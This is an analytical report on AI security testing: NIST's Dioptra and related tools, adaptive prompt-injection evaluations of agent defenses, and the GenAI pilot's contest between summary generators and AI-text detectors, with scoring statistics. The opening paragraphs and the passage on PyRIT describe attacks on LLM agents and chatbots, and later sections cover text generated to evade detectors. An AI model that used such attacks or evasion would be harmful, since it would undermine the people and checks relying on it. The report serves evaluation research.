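Progent, a defense that restricts what an AI agent may do, also did well when its developers tested it with adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. LaunchSafe Research repeated the experiment with a weaker model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), and pointed out that an attack can succeed only if the agent is capable of doing what the attacker wants. A weak agent may therefore seem secure because it is incompetent, and become less secure when its owner upgrades the model.

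*RAISED* (2026) describes another defense for agents and an automated adaptive attack used to test it. In most cases, none of the attack's early attempts succeeded even partly, so it had nothing to improve on. The paper does not present this as a success for the defense, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims robustness only against fixed attacks, which is reasonable for a system that attackers can't query repeatedly but weak for a public chatbot.

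### Which models can Dioptra reach?

Inside Telecom's *NISIT'S Dioptra Tool to Assess AI Systems' Cybersecurity Threat Detection* reported in 2024 that Dioptra worked only with models that users could download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama. Best of AI's *NIST releases a tool for testing AI model risk*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of an unsupported model.

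This limit seems to apply only to what NIST supplies, because users can write the connection to a company's server themselves. It seems largely unchanged in version 1.1.0, from February 2026, since NIST still lists no ready-made worker for commercial services.

Even with a working connection, a company's interface restricts what anyone can test:

| | Model on the user's own machine | Model behind a company's interface |
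|---|---|---|
| What the tester can see | Weights, gradients and outputs | Outputs, sometimes with scores |
| Evasion and prompt attacks | With or without gradients | Without gradients |
| Poisoning the training data | Possible if the user can retrain the model | Usually impossible |
| Repeating the test later | Possible with a saved copy | Only if the company keeps the same version |

Lack of access to gradients hinders attacks on language models less than attacks on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work with the text itself. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since an adaptive attack can take thousands of queries and the model's provider may charge for each one. A contract may also forbid the test. In JD Supra's *AI Testing*, lawyers advise customers to check their license and the provider's usage policy before they use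 Dioptra to test a commercial service.

### Other tools that supply attacks or organize tests

Dioptra belongs to a group of free tools with overlapping purposes. Some supply the attacks, and others organize experiments with them.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses. It covers evasion, poisoning, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. ART complements Dioptra, since a user can wrap an ART attack in a Dioptra task and have Dioptra record the result.

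Armory is the closest equivalent to Dioptra. It came out of GARD, a DARPA program on defenses against deception, and runs repeatable tests of defenses in prepared scenarios. According to DARPA, it takes many of its attacks from ART and its datasets and scenarios from MITRE. Armory thus gives users more ready-made tests, while Dioptra leaves more of the design to them and emphasizes record-keeping more.

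Microsoft's PyRIT and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect are mainly for generative models. PyRIT attacks a chatbot using methods such as rewriting a prompt or continuing over several turns, then scores the answers. Inspect's users build a test from a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers and a rule for scoring them, and can run it on commercial or local models.

| Tool | From | Main function | Best suited to |
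|---|---|---|---|
| ART | An open-source project | Supplies attacks and defenses | Predictive models |
| Armory | DARPA's GARD program | Organizes tests, with attacks from ART | Defenses for predictive models |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Supplies attacks and runs them | Chatbots and other generative models |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Organizes tests | Language models and agents |
| Dioptra | NIST | Organizes tests and records their history | Predictive models, others with extra work |

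Someone who wants to test a chatbot this week would do so faster with PyRIT or Inspect. Dioptra makes more sense for a laboratory that expects to run hundreds of related experiments and has to explain later exactly what it did.

### Who uses Dioptra?

There is little public evidence that anyone outside the project uses Dioptra regularly. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that feedback from users had helped shape the software, but did not name any of them. No well-known study of attacks or defenses reports using Dioptra. Tramèr and colleagues used the attack library Foolbox for their k-Winners Take All experiments, and Nasr and colleagues used public benchmarks for language models. Other researchers may have used Dioptra without mentioning it, or in unpublished work, such as a company's tests of its own product.

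NIST's own plans for Dioptra are vague. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the NCCoE's overview of its projects, the center is developing practical guidance with "a test platform like Dioptra", which could mean a different platform. The center lists the Dioptra project as "Preparing Draft", and a separate project on vision for self-driving vehicles is developing its own dataset and testbed.

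The Department of Defense has built its own tools. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's data and AI office (CDAO), describes a program called JATIC that gives the military common testing tools. These were at first for models that classify images or detect objects, which are also the models Dioptra handled best. HEART, the JATIC library for adversarial attacks, is a selection from ART, so the department's shared program does not base its attacks on Dioptra, though some military laboratory could use it.

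MITRE is well documented as a builder of Dioptra, but not as a user. It supplied most of Dioptra's listed authors and also contributed to GARD. One of those authors, Keith Manville, worked on a dataset that GARD distributes. That dataset, described in *APRICOT* by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, contains more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. The two testbeds therefore share some people and expertise, which may explain why they look alike.

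Activity on GitHub, where NIST publishes the code, is also better evidence of development than of use. One undated copy of NIST's code contains 700 commits, or saved sets of changes. Together with the releases of July 2024 and February 2026, these commits point to steady work on the software, but they don't show how many people run it.

Recommendations of Dioptra are easier to find than evidence of its use. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the software, and a JD Supra article discusses how to use it safely, but neither shows that an organization has tested a model with it.

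### Can a buyer check a developer's claims?

In its announcement, quoted by ADMIN Magazine, NIST said it hoped Dioptra would help government agencies and small to medium-sized businesses "assess AI developers' claims about their systems' performance". NIST also mentions tests during purchasing and audits in its description of version 1.1.0. In 2022, it told Nextgov that even consumers might eventually use the testbed to verify how a product had been assessed.

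Dioptra is better for refuting claims than for confirming them, because the accuracy measured under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest allowed attack. Suppose a developer says that an image classifier is 85% accurate under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. An agency attacks the classifier within that limit on 1,000 suitable images and measures 60% accuracy. The sampling error is only about three percentage points, so the claim is almost certainly false for images like these. If the agency measures 85%, a stronger attack might still refute the claim. In either case, the developer can use Dioptra's records to rerun the test and dispute the details.

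A large agency with machine learning staff could do this today for a model it can download, but a small business would find it much harder. SC Media reported that experiments typically need significant computing power and that NIST had officially tested Dioptra on a server with four graphics processors. The ready-made containers in version 1.1.0 make installation easier, but the business would still need someone to choose the attacks, write the code and adapt the attacks to the defense. If its AI product is a chatbot on another company's server, the business would also have to build most of the test itself.

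NIST's aim is therefore realistic for some agencies but doubtful for most small businesses. There is no prominent public case of either kind of buyer using Dioptra to catch a developer in a false claim.

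## How the GenAI pilot set text generators against detectors

In a Dioptra experiment, one user chooses both the attack and the defense. NIST's GenAI pilot, launched in April 2024, gave these jobs to rival teams. Some built generators, which wrote summaries of news articles. Others built discriminators, or detectors, which had to tell those summaries from ones people had written. A team could enter on one side or both.

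THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* described the program as part of NIST's response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which called for standards for detecting AI-generated content.

### What each side had to do

A generator received a topic and about 25 news articles, and had to answer the topic in a summary of at most 250 words. The material came from NIST's old summarization contests, very probably the 2007 round. Dang (2007), in *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, gives a typical topic from that year, numbered D0715, about which countries have signed the Ottawa Treaty against land mines, which have refused and why, and how effective the treaty has been. A sample entry in NIST's *GenAI T2T Discriminators Evalplan* (2024), the rulebook for detection teams, is numbered D0701, which is further evidence that the pilot reused the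 2007 topics.

The summaries had to be plain text, and no one could edit them by hand. NIST told the teams to write for a senior analyst who would base decisions on the summary, and it gave no bonus for shorter summaries.

The detectors scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be AI-made. They received the summaries without the articles, so they could not check facts or identify copied sentences.

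### Two rounds of writing and three of detection

The two sides took turns, and each new batch of generated text became part of the next test for the detectors:

1. NIST had two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarize ten topics. It mixed the results with human summaries of the same topics, and the detection teams scored this first test set.
2. The generator teams summarized the same ten topics.
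3. NIST combined their summaries with more of its own and more human ones to make the second test set, which the detection teams scored.
4. The generator teams received all 45 topics.
5. The detection teams scored a third test set that included this new text. The pilot's last round ended on January 27, 2025, about six weeks later than NIST had planned.

Iyer and colleagues give the make-up of each test set:

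| Test set | Topics | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Generator teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 0 | 104 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 270 | 530 |
| 3 | 45 | 180 | 108 | 180 | 1,215 | 1,683 |

In the third set, AI wrote 1,503 summaries and humans wrote 180. GPT-3.5 has fewer summaries than GPT-4 because it could not take in all the articles for some topics, so it covered only 27 of the 45. Any comparison of the two models is therefore partly affected by the difference in topics.

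Each test set includes all of the previous one, so when the detection teams received the third set, they had already worked with nearly a third of it. They had seen their own scores but never the correct answers. Better results in a later round could come partly from familiarity with the old items.

Iyer and colleagues compare the format to the generative adversarial networks used for deepfakes. The two halves of such a network go through thousands of exchanges in training, but the pilot's generator teams had one chance to respond to rival detectors, between their first and second rounds. In NIST's original schedule, the detectors' results on the second set were due on October 18, 2024, and the third set was to come out on November 4. In those 17 days, the generator teams had to study the final results and write new summaries, and NIST had to approve them.

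Other contests give detection teams more information. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest with a similar name but no connection to NIST, whose organizers told participants in advance which kinds of text and which language models to expect, and withheld only particular articles. In NIST's pilot, detection teams faced text from systems that other teams had built and could keep changing. This is closer to what a website faces with unknown spammers, but it makes a poor score harder to explain, because the cause could be the model, the prompt or later processing.

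### The baselines

NIST needed its own generators to start the first round, and its own detectors to give the generator teams early feedback. The detectors were RADAR and an OpenAI classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

Hu, Chen and Ho's *RADAR* (2023) describes a training method that resembles the pilot on a small scale and involves three language models. The first completes the openings of human texts to produce AI text. The second paraphrases this text and learns to get it past the detector. The third is the detector, which learns from human texts, the original AI texts and the paraphrases. The aim is a detector that still works after someone has reworded the AI text.

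When a generator team submitted its summaries, NIST ran a baseline detector on them and showed the result on the generators' leaderboard. The team could see how well its text fooled that detector before any rival had scored it. It could also tune its text to the baseline, but this would not necessarily help against other detectors.

### Checks and rules

NIST's software checked each submission before scoring it. For generators, it confirmed that the file had the right format and included a summary for every required topic. It rejected summaries that were empty or longer than 250 words. It then removed stray spaces, fixed encoding problems and ran two filters for toxic language. If a summary failed the filters, NIST either left it out or sent the team a warning.

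The software checked that each detector submission scored every summary, that all scores were between 0 and 1, and that they came from a single version of the system. It also looked for submissions in which every score was the same. According to Lee and Iyer, one detector entry in the pilot nevertheless gave every summary a 1, so either NIST added this check later or the check did not block such entries. Lee and Iyer wrote that NIST would have to remove them before drawing conclusions.

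Software could not enforce some of the rules. Detection teams agreed not to read or label the test summaries themselves, and not to train or tune their systems on them. They also had to score each summary independently, so that a detector could not compare the many summaries of one topic and look for outliers. Unlike in TrojAI, the teams ran their detectors themselves and uploaded only the scores, so NIST had to trust them to follow these rules.

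Each team could submit once every 24 hours, and the schedule allowed about two months for the first test set. That was enough for some 60 attempts at 104 summaries, so a persistent team could have gained a good deal by luck. But the rules forbade participants to advertise their results, so they had little commercial reason to try.

### The Brier score

The April 2024 rulebook made AUC the main measure. NIST later added the Brier score, which, unlike AUC, depends on the size of the detectors' scores as well as their order. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for judging forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain.

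For an AI-made text with the score $p$, the ideal score is 1 and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$. For a human text, the ideal is 0 and the penalty is $p^2$. NIST averages the two kinds separately. **BrierT** covers the $n_1$ AI-made texts, which NIST calls targets, and **BrierN** covers the $n_0$ human texts, or nontargets:

$$\text{BrierT} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}(1-p_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{BrierN} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}p_i^2$$

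In the six-text example from the first section, the AI texts scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their penalties are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, so BrierT is 0.177. The human texts scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with penalties of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, so BrierN is 0.10.

Dividing all six scores by 100 keeps their order, so AUC is still 0.89. But the AI texts now score 0.009, 0.006 and 0.004, and BrierT rises to 0.99. Dividing the scores by 100 and then adding 0.99 squeezes them into the top of the range instead. The table compares these versions with a detector that always answers 0.5. The last column shows the results if a user flags every text that scores above 0.5.

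| Scores | AUC | BrierT | BrierN | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.177 | 0.10 | 2 AI, 0 human |
| Divided by 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | None |
| Squeezed between 0.99 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.00002 | 0.99 | All six |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |

The first three rows have the same AUC, but a school could use only the first detector as it is, because the second would miss every AI text and the third would accuse every honest student. This is why NIST reports BrierT and BrierN along with AUC. It sometimes also uses BrierMax, the larger of the two, which is low only if a detector does well on both kinds of text.

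To combine the two into a single Brier score, one needs a weight $\lambda$ for the AI-made texts:

$$\text{BS} = \lambda\,\text{BrierT} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{BrierN}$$

By convention, $\lambda$ is 1/2, which weights AI and human text equally. If NIST had simply averaged the penalties over all 1,683 summaries in the third test set, AI text would have made up 89% of the weight. A detector that gave every summary a 1 would have had a Brier score of 0.11, which would look excellent. With equal weights it gets 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

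### Calibration

A detector is **calibrated** if its scores can be read as probabilities. Of all the texts it scores at 0.7, about 70% should be AI-made. The Brier score rewards this. Suppose the evidence in a text makes it AI-made with probability $q$, and the detector gives it the score $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the detector reports exactly $q$, so a team gains nothing on average by exaggerating. The second term is the uncertainty that remains, which is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and zero when the text leaves no doubt. A Brier score can therefore be high because the detector's scores are badly calibrated or because the texts are hard to tell apart, and it is impossible to tell which from the Brier score alone.

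BrierT and BrierN lack this protection when taken separately. A detector that always answers 1 gets a perfect BrierT and the worst possible BrierN.

Iyer and colleagues consider a BrierN above 0.25 a sign of poor calibration. For a test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, one can prove that they are right:

- If a detector is calibrated, a share $1-p$ of the texts it scores at $p$ are human, and each of those has a penalty of $p^2$.
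- Since half of all texts are human, BrierN is twice the average of $(1-p)p^2$ over all texts.
- The factor $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, so $(1-p)p^2$ is never more than $p/4$.
- The average score of a calibrated detector on an even mix is 1/2, so BrierN is at most 2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.25.

The same argument applies to BrierT. But the third test set was far from an even mix. A detector that gave every summary a score of 0.89 would have been well calibrated for that set, yet its BrierN would have been about 0.80. So "poorly calibrated" in NIST's results means poorly calibrated for an even mix.

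Users have to make the same adjustment. If a detector is calibrated for an even mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is AI-written. In the school from the first section, only 20 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, so the odds before scoring are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%, so an essay that scores 0.9 was still probably written by a person.

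The pilot's teams also had little reason at first to care about calibration, because the rules ranked them by AUC and required only a "confidence score", which did not have to be a probability. A bad BrierT from an early round may reflect a team that was aiming for a good AUC.

### Two ways for a generator to win

Iyer and colleagues define success for a generator in two ways. Detectors can score its text the same as human text, which gives an AUC of about 0.5, or score it as more human than text people wrote, which gives an AUC below 0.5 and a BrierT close to 1. The first definition is about whether a machine can do a person's writing job. The second matters more for security, since an adversary wants readers and filters to accept the text as human.

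Suppose a detector gives the three human summaries 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, as before, and then scores two generators:

| Generator | Scores for its summaries | AUC | BrierT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 0 | 0.94 |

A succeeds by the first definition, because nobody could use these scores to separate its summaries from the human ones. B succeeds by the second, because a user who trusts the detector will confidently accept all of its summaries as human. But B fails by the first, because the detector separates its summaries from human ones perfectly, though in the wrong direction. Anyone who learned this could reverse the scores and catch B every time, so deceiving a detector is easier to undo than matching human writing.

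An AUC of 0.5 is also an awkward target because, as Lee and Iyer point out, AUC depends on the human texts as well as the generator's. If the human summaries had scored 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, A's AUC would have risen from 0.5 to 1 even though A's own summaries were the same. Its BrierT would still be 0.57. A team that wants a goal under its own control may therefore aim for the lowest possible detection scores.

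Either kind of success can also come from a bad detector. One that gives every text a score near 0 produces an AUC of around 0.5 and a BrierT near 1 for every generator, however clumsy the writing. A generator's results are informative only if it fools detectors that catch other generators. NIST acknowledged on *GenAI*, the first web page for the challenge, that finding the best generators takes "the most competent humans and discriminators". The pilot had no human judges, however, so "indistinguishable" in its results means indistinguishable to the software that teams happened to enter. NIST excluded from its analysis all pairs in which one team had built both the generator and the detector.

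The contest could have avoided calibration by having detectors compare texts in pairs. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* mentions another contest that gave each detector two texts, at least one of them human, and had it pick the human one. If each pair has one AI text and one human text, and the detector scores each text separately, its expected share of correct picks is its AUC. This method is simple and fair, but it doesn't help an editor who has a single suspicious article and nothing to compare it with.

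### Human text from before language models

The human summaries are older than ChatGPT, so their authorship is not in doubt. Organizers collecting new summaries today would have to trust that the writers hadn't used AI, or watch them work. The old material also came with four human summaries per topic at no extra cost.

The same choice also limited the variety of human writing in the test. The articles date from 1996 to 2000, and according to Dang, ten NIST assessors wrote all of the 2007 summaries, an average of 18 each. If a detector mistook one assessor's style for a machine's, its false positive rate could be around 10%, while with ten other writers it might be zero. The 180 summaries are therefore weaker evidence about people in general than 180 texts by different authors would be. A detector could also do well by learning how NIST's assessors wrote, which would not help it with student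 essays or product reviews.

The human text was not secret either. NIST's *Past Data* (2002) offers the material from past summarization contests, including the human summaries, to organizations that sign a user agreement. A team with these files could have looked up each test summary and marked every match as human. That would have broken the rules, and there is no evidence that anyone did it, but NIST relied on the teams' honesty to prevent it, whereas TrojAI had relied on hidden data. The summaries may also have ended up in the training data of some language models, and the effect of this contamination on the detectors is hard to predict.

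In 2007, people could have told machine summaries from human ones without a detector. In Dang's results, the best machine's summaries averaged 3.4 out of 5 for how well they answered the topics, while the lowest-rated person's averaged 4.5. Many systems then strung together sentences taken from the articles. Two of the machine summaries that Dang reproduces on the land mine treaty contain nearly identical sentences about France and Germany.

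That old method could be a loophole in the contest, because a generator that copies sentences from the articles submits text that a journalist wrote, which a detector could reasonably classify as human. The task instructions that Iyer and colleagues reprint do not forbid copying, and the detectors did not have access to the articles. NIST listed measures that would reveal copying, such as the share of new phrases in a summary, but a generator's success did not depend on them.

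### Mixed authorship and truth

The pilot assumed that each summary was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Iyer and colleagues state that it ignored texts that someone had used AI to rephrase, correct or edit. This assumption keeps the scoring simple, because BrierT needs a correct answer of 1 and BrierN a correct answer of 0, and neither fits a mixed text. But many people now write with some help from AI, and the pilot did not test how detectors would score their work. A school that forbids AI ghostwriting but allows grammar correction would need to know this.

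NIST also did not judge whether the summaries were true. A generator could invent a signatory to the land mine treaty and still win, and an accurate summary could lose because its style was too smooth. This scoring fits badly with the instruction to write for an analyst who has to make decisions, but it meant that nobody had to check the facts in 1,503 machine summaries.

NIST's scoring software compared the generators' summaries with the source articles. Iyer and colleagues list several automatic measures of quality that NIST could use, including SummaQA, which is based on answering questions, and BLANC, which measures how much better a language model handles the article's text when it also has the summary. NIST hoped to combine such measures into a detector of its own. These measures did not determine which generators succeeded, so a team had no reason to make its summary more useful if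 that also made it easier to detect.

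## What the GenAI pilot found and how far its numbers reach

Detectors won more than half of the pilot's matches against generators, though some entries on both sides failed completely. In NIST's final report, Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors "remain reasonably effective" and improved over the three rounds. The results support the conclusion about effectiveness fairly well, but they support the one about improvement only weakly.

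### Who took part

NIST counted 172 registrations for the pilot, which came from 83 organizations according to Lee and Iyer, but only 14 organizations submitted anything. They formed six generator teams and 11 detector teams, with four teams doing both. Six of the detector teams came from companies, four from universities and one from a government body.

An entry is one full set of results. For a generator, that means one summary for each topic, and for a detector, one score for each summary. NIST received 48 generator entries and 348 detector entries:

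| Round | Teams | Entries | Entries from the most active team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators, first | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Generators, second | 3 | 21 | 17 or more |
| Detectors, first | 11 | 50 | 14 |
| Detectors, second | 8 | 137 | 47 |
| Detectors, third | 6 | 161, including one from NIST | 92 |

A few teams therefore dominate the results. One company, coded 87a8c in the report, made at least 17 of the 21 generator entries in the second round. (The exact number is unclear because the appendix lists only 20 entries.) Including its earlier entries, it supplied at least 885 of the 1,503 AI summaries in the third test set, or 59%, so the overall results of the last round depend heavily on how easy its text was to recognize.

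NIST's report identifies teams only by such codes, so readers can't learn from it how the best detectors work. That is a step back from TREC, where teams explained their methods to one another. NIST did hold a workshop on the pilot in March 2025, where Lee and Iyer said they would like more developers of leading models to take part.

### Fifty detector entries against two OpenAI models

In the first round, the detectors scored 40 human summaries, 40 by GPT-4 and 24 by GPT-3.5. The best entry, from a university team called 6655b, had an AUC of 1.000 against GPT-4 and 0.996 against GPT-3.5. Its BrierN of 0.051 means it usually gave human summaries low scores. But a good result for one version of a detector doesn't guarantee a good result for another. Another entry from the same team had an AUC of only 0.48 against GPT-3.5, slightly worse than guessing. It scored practically every summary at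 or near 0, so its BrierT was 1.000, the worst possible.

Even the perfect AUC may overstate the detector's accuracy. A detector that falsely flags 7% of human texts has about a 5% chance of making no mistake on 40 of them. The score was also the best of 50 entries, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

NIST lists 16 entries that did well on all three measures against GPT-4 and 12 that did well on all three against GPT-3.5. All 12 had a higher AUC against GPT-4, the newer model, than against GPT-3.5. But nine of the 12 came from one university team, and GPT-3.5 had summarized only six of the ten topics, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4's summaries were easier to detect. Across all 50 entries, NIST found no statistically significant difference between the two models (p = 0.11 for AUC and 0.07 for BrierT).

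The report's abstract states that AI summaries "increasingly resemble human writing", which may well be true, but the pilot did not show it. Its only direct comparison of an older model with a newer one found no clear difference, and the newer model did worse against the better detectors.

### Complete failures in the last round

For the second round, NIST published mostly color-coded charts. In these charts, some generators beat most detectors on AUC, but only a few did so on BrierT. For the third round, NIST also listed the most extreme results.

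In 27 of roughly 8,000 possible pairings of a generator entry with a detector entry, or about 1 in 300, AUC was at most 0.5 and BrierT at least 0.99. These criteria cover only complete failures, in which the detector was almost certain that the AI summaries were written by humans. A detector with an AUC of 0.6 and a BrierT of 0.5 would be of little use, but it would not meet the criteria.

The 27 pairings are also not independent. Eight of them involve four entries from team 6655b that had identical results against the same two generator entries. The four were probably versions of nearly the same detector.

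Twenty of the 27 pairings rest on just ten AI summaries each, because they involve generator entries from the first round, when there were only ten topics. With so few texts, AUC varies a lot by chance. For a detector that guesses, with $m$ AI texts and $n$ human texts, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 10 AI summaries and 180 human ones, the standard error of a guessing detector's AUC is 0.094, so its AUC would usually be between 0.32 and 0.68. Eleven of the 20 pairings fall in that range. These results show that the detector could not recognize the generator's text, but not that it scored the text as more human than human writing. With 45 AI summaries, as in the second generator round, the range narrows to between 0.41 and 0.59.

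A detector from the company 18126 had an AUC of 0.0083 against a generator from the university team 804fe, which is far too low to be chance. Ten AI summaries and 180 human ones make 1,800 pairs, so the AI summary had the higher score in only 15 of them, counting a tie as half. The detector separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked the AI summaries below the human ones. Perhaps it had learned to treat some feature as a sign of human writing, and that feature was common in this generator's text.

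Reversing the scores would turn 0.0083 into 0.9917, but only for this generator. A user with a suspicious text doesn't know which generator produced it, so they can't know when to reverse the score.

### A detector on both lists

NIST also listed the 41 best pairings, those with an AUC of at least 0.995 and both Brier scores below 0.0125. The headings for the two entry-number columns appear to be swapped, since the list shows entry 409 as a generator and the appendix shows it as a detector. The team codes are in the right columns.

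Entry 397, a detector from 18126, is on both lists. Against seven generator entries its AUC was 0.9972, and against four others it was 0.4972. Both figures make sense if the detector answered only 0 or 1 and gave a 1 to exactly one of the 180 human summaries:

- If every AI summary gets a 1, each one ties with that human summary and beats the other 179. AUC is (179 + 0.5)/180, or 0.9972.
- If every AI summary gets a 0, each one ties with 179 human summaries and loses to one. AUC is (179 × 0.5)/180, or 0.4972.

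The detector's BrierN was 0.0056, or 1/180. It caught everything from seven generator entries and nothing from four. All seven came from the company 87a8c, but so did two of the four, so its results varied even within one company's text. Testing it against only one of these entries would have made it look either excellent or useless.

The most impressive detector was number 409, from the company b3cd9, which accounts for 26 of the 41 best pairings. In one of them, against GPT-4, it reached an AUC of 0.9972 on 180 AI summaries. Its BrierN of 0.0062 is consistent with a single false alarm among the 180 human summaries. The company submitted only one entry in each round, so it had almost no chance to tune its detector to the test, which makes its result more trustworthy than the best of 92 attempts. Still, one error in 180 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%.

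### Did the detectors improve?

Iyer and colleagues base this claim on the AUC scores of all entries, more of which were close to 1 in each successive round. Lee and Iyer also calculated how often detectors "won", a rate that rose from 52% in the first round to 56% in the second and 76% in the third.

A detector won a pairing if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT below 0.25. Neither condition limits false alarms. The detector in the last section whose scores all lay between 0.99 and 1 would have won, even though it flagged every human text. A team with a mediocre detector could raise its win rate just by raising all its scores. This may explain some of the increase from 56% to 76%, since NIST had begun to report Brier scores, so teams had a reason to adjust their scores.

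The test also changed between rounds. The third set had new topics and a lot of text from 87a8c, which may have been easier or harder to recognize than the earlier text. Five of the 11 detector teams had left by then. One of them had an entry with an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-4, but two others had reached 0.985 and 0.987, so it is hard to tell whether the departures raised or lowered the average.

NIST's comparison also counts entries rather than teams. Three teams made 150 of the 161 entries in the last round, and team 18126 alone made 92. If only those three teams improved, the chart would still show a general improvement.

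Practice on the test may also have raised scores. Of the 180 human summaries in the third set, 100 had already been in the second, and 40 had been in all three. Every generator's AUC includes the human summaries, so familiarity with them helps against all generators. Participants also saw their scores after each entry. If the last round opened on schedule, participant 18126 submitted about once a day for 12 weeks. With that many attempts, it could have fitted its detector to the test without breaking the rules. TrojAI kept a separate set of models to check for this, but the pilot had no separate test set.

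The best evidence of real progress comes from b3cd9, because it submitted only once per round. Its AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.006. A change this large suggests that its detector improved, though the added topics might have been easier.

A cleaner test would run the first-round detectors on the third test set, much as Buckley ran newer search systems on the 1992 TREC collection. NIST could not do this itself because the teams kept their detectors and uploaded only scores. Iyer and colleagues left a closer analysis by entry and topic to a later publication.

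### What a good score means for an accusation

NIST's leaderboard includes the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts at that setting, and a publisher runs it on 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them AI-made. It flags 90 of the AI manuscripts and also 90 of the 900 human ones. Half of the flags are wrong, compared with nearly three in four for the school in the first section.

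In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is AI-made, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of wrong accusations is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of AI texts:

| Share of texts that are AI-made | Wrong accusations with 10% false positives | Wrong accusations with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
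| 89%, as in the pilot's third test set | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% |
| 2% | 84% | 35% |

The same detector would seem almost infallible on the pilot's test set, but half of the publisher's accusations would be wrong. Catching all 100 AI manuscripts rather than 90 would lower that share only to 47%. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% instead would lower it to 9%.

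A publisher therefore needs a more precise false positive rate than the pilot can provide. One percent of 180 human summaries is fewer than two, so a single unusual summary can change a 1% estimate by about half. Lee and Iyer warned that the results do not automatically carry over to real applications, and that they reported only descriptive statistics, without measures of uncertainty. They described the pilot as preparation for a larger study.

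### Detectors in other contests

PAN, a series of contests in text forensics, has a similar format. It works with ELOQUENT, a contest whose teams try to generate text that PAN's detectors will miss. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 detectors and a test set of more than 5,000 texts, including essays, news and 19th-century fiction. As in TrojAI, teams submitted their software and the organizers ran it. Twenty-one of the 24 also published a description of their method.

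The winning detector falsely flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of AI texts. The rest did much worse, with the median detector falsely flagging about 7% of human texts and missing about 13% of AI texts. If one text in ten were AI-made, about two in five of the texts the median detector flagged would be human-written. For comparison, the organizers supplied a simple program that looks only at how often words and short phrases occur. It falsely flagged 10.6% of human texts and missed 9.3% of AI texts, which is close to the detector in the publisher's example. Only eight of the 24 teams beat the simple program.

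PAN ranks detectors by the average of five measures, including AUC and a Brier score on which higher is better. One detector flagged every human text as AI-made and still averaged 0.87, partly because most of the test texts were AI-made. A buyer who looked only at the average would not have known that the detector was unusable.

PAN held the contest again in 2026. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the language models had to imitate a particular human author, and the test set could include models that the teams had not been told about. In the final ranking, reported in Thorat's *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), the top two teams averaged 0.975 and 0.974, against 0.728 for a baseline that could not tell human from AI text. The 2025 winner still worked well on the new test set. It averaged 0.968 when the organizers ran it again, and only those two teams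 beat it.

Other detectors did not do as well on new data. A detector by Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set but 0.891 on the new one, which put it in seventh place. In another PAN task, telling whether a person or an AI had written the solution to a problem, one of Condrey's classifiers dropped further, from 0.97 on practice data to 0.69 on the test. All the training problems were mathematical, while 84% of the test problems came from other fields, mostly business. The classifier had relied on clues such as the heading "Final Answer", which one AI model used in its mathematical solutions. The heading appeared in 94% of the training solutions and in none of the test solutions.

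Thorat found a similar weakness in the collections that researchers use to build and test detectors. A language model with only 4 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.967 on RAID, a large benchmark for AI-text detection. This suggests that such collections contain superficial clues that a detector can use without learning much about AI writing. Thorat also trained small detectors on one collection and tested them on others. One detector's AUC fell from 0.98 within its own collection to 0.64 elsewhere.

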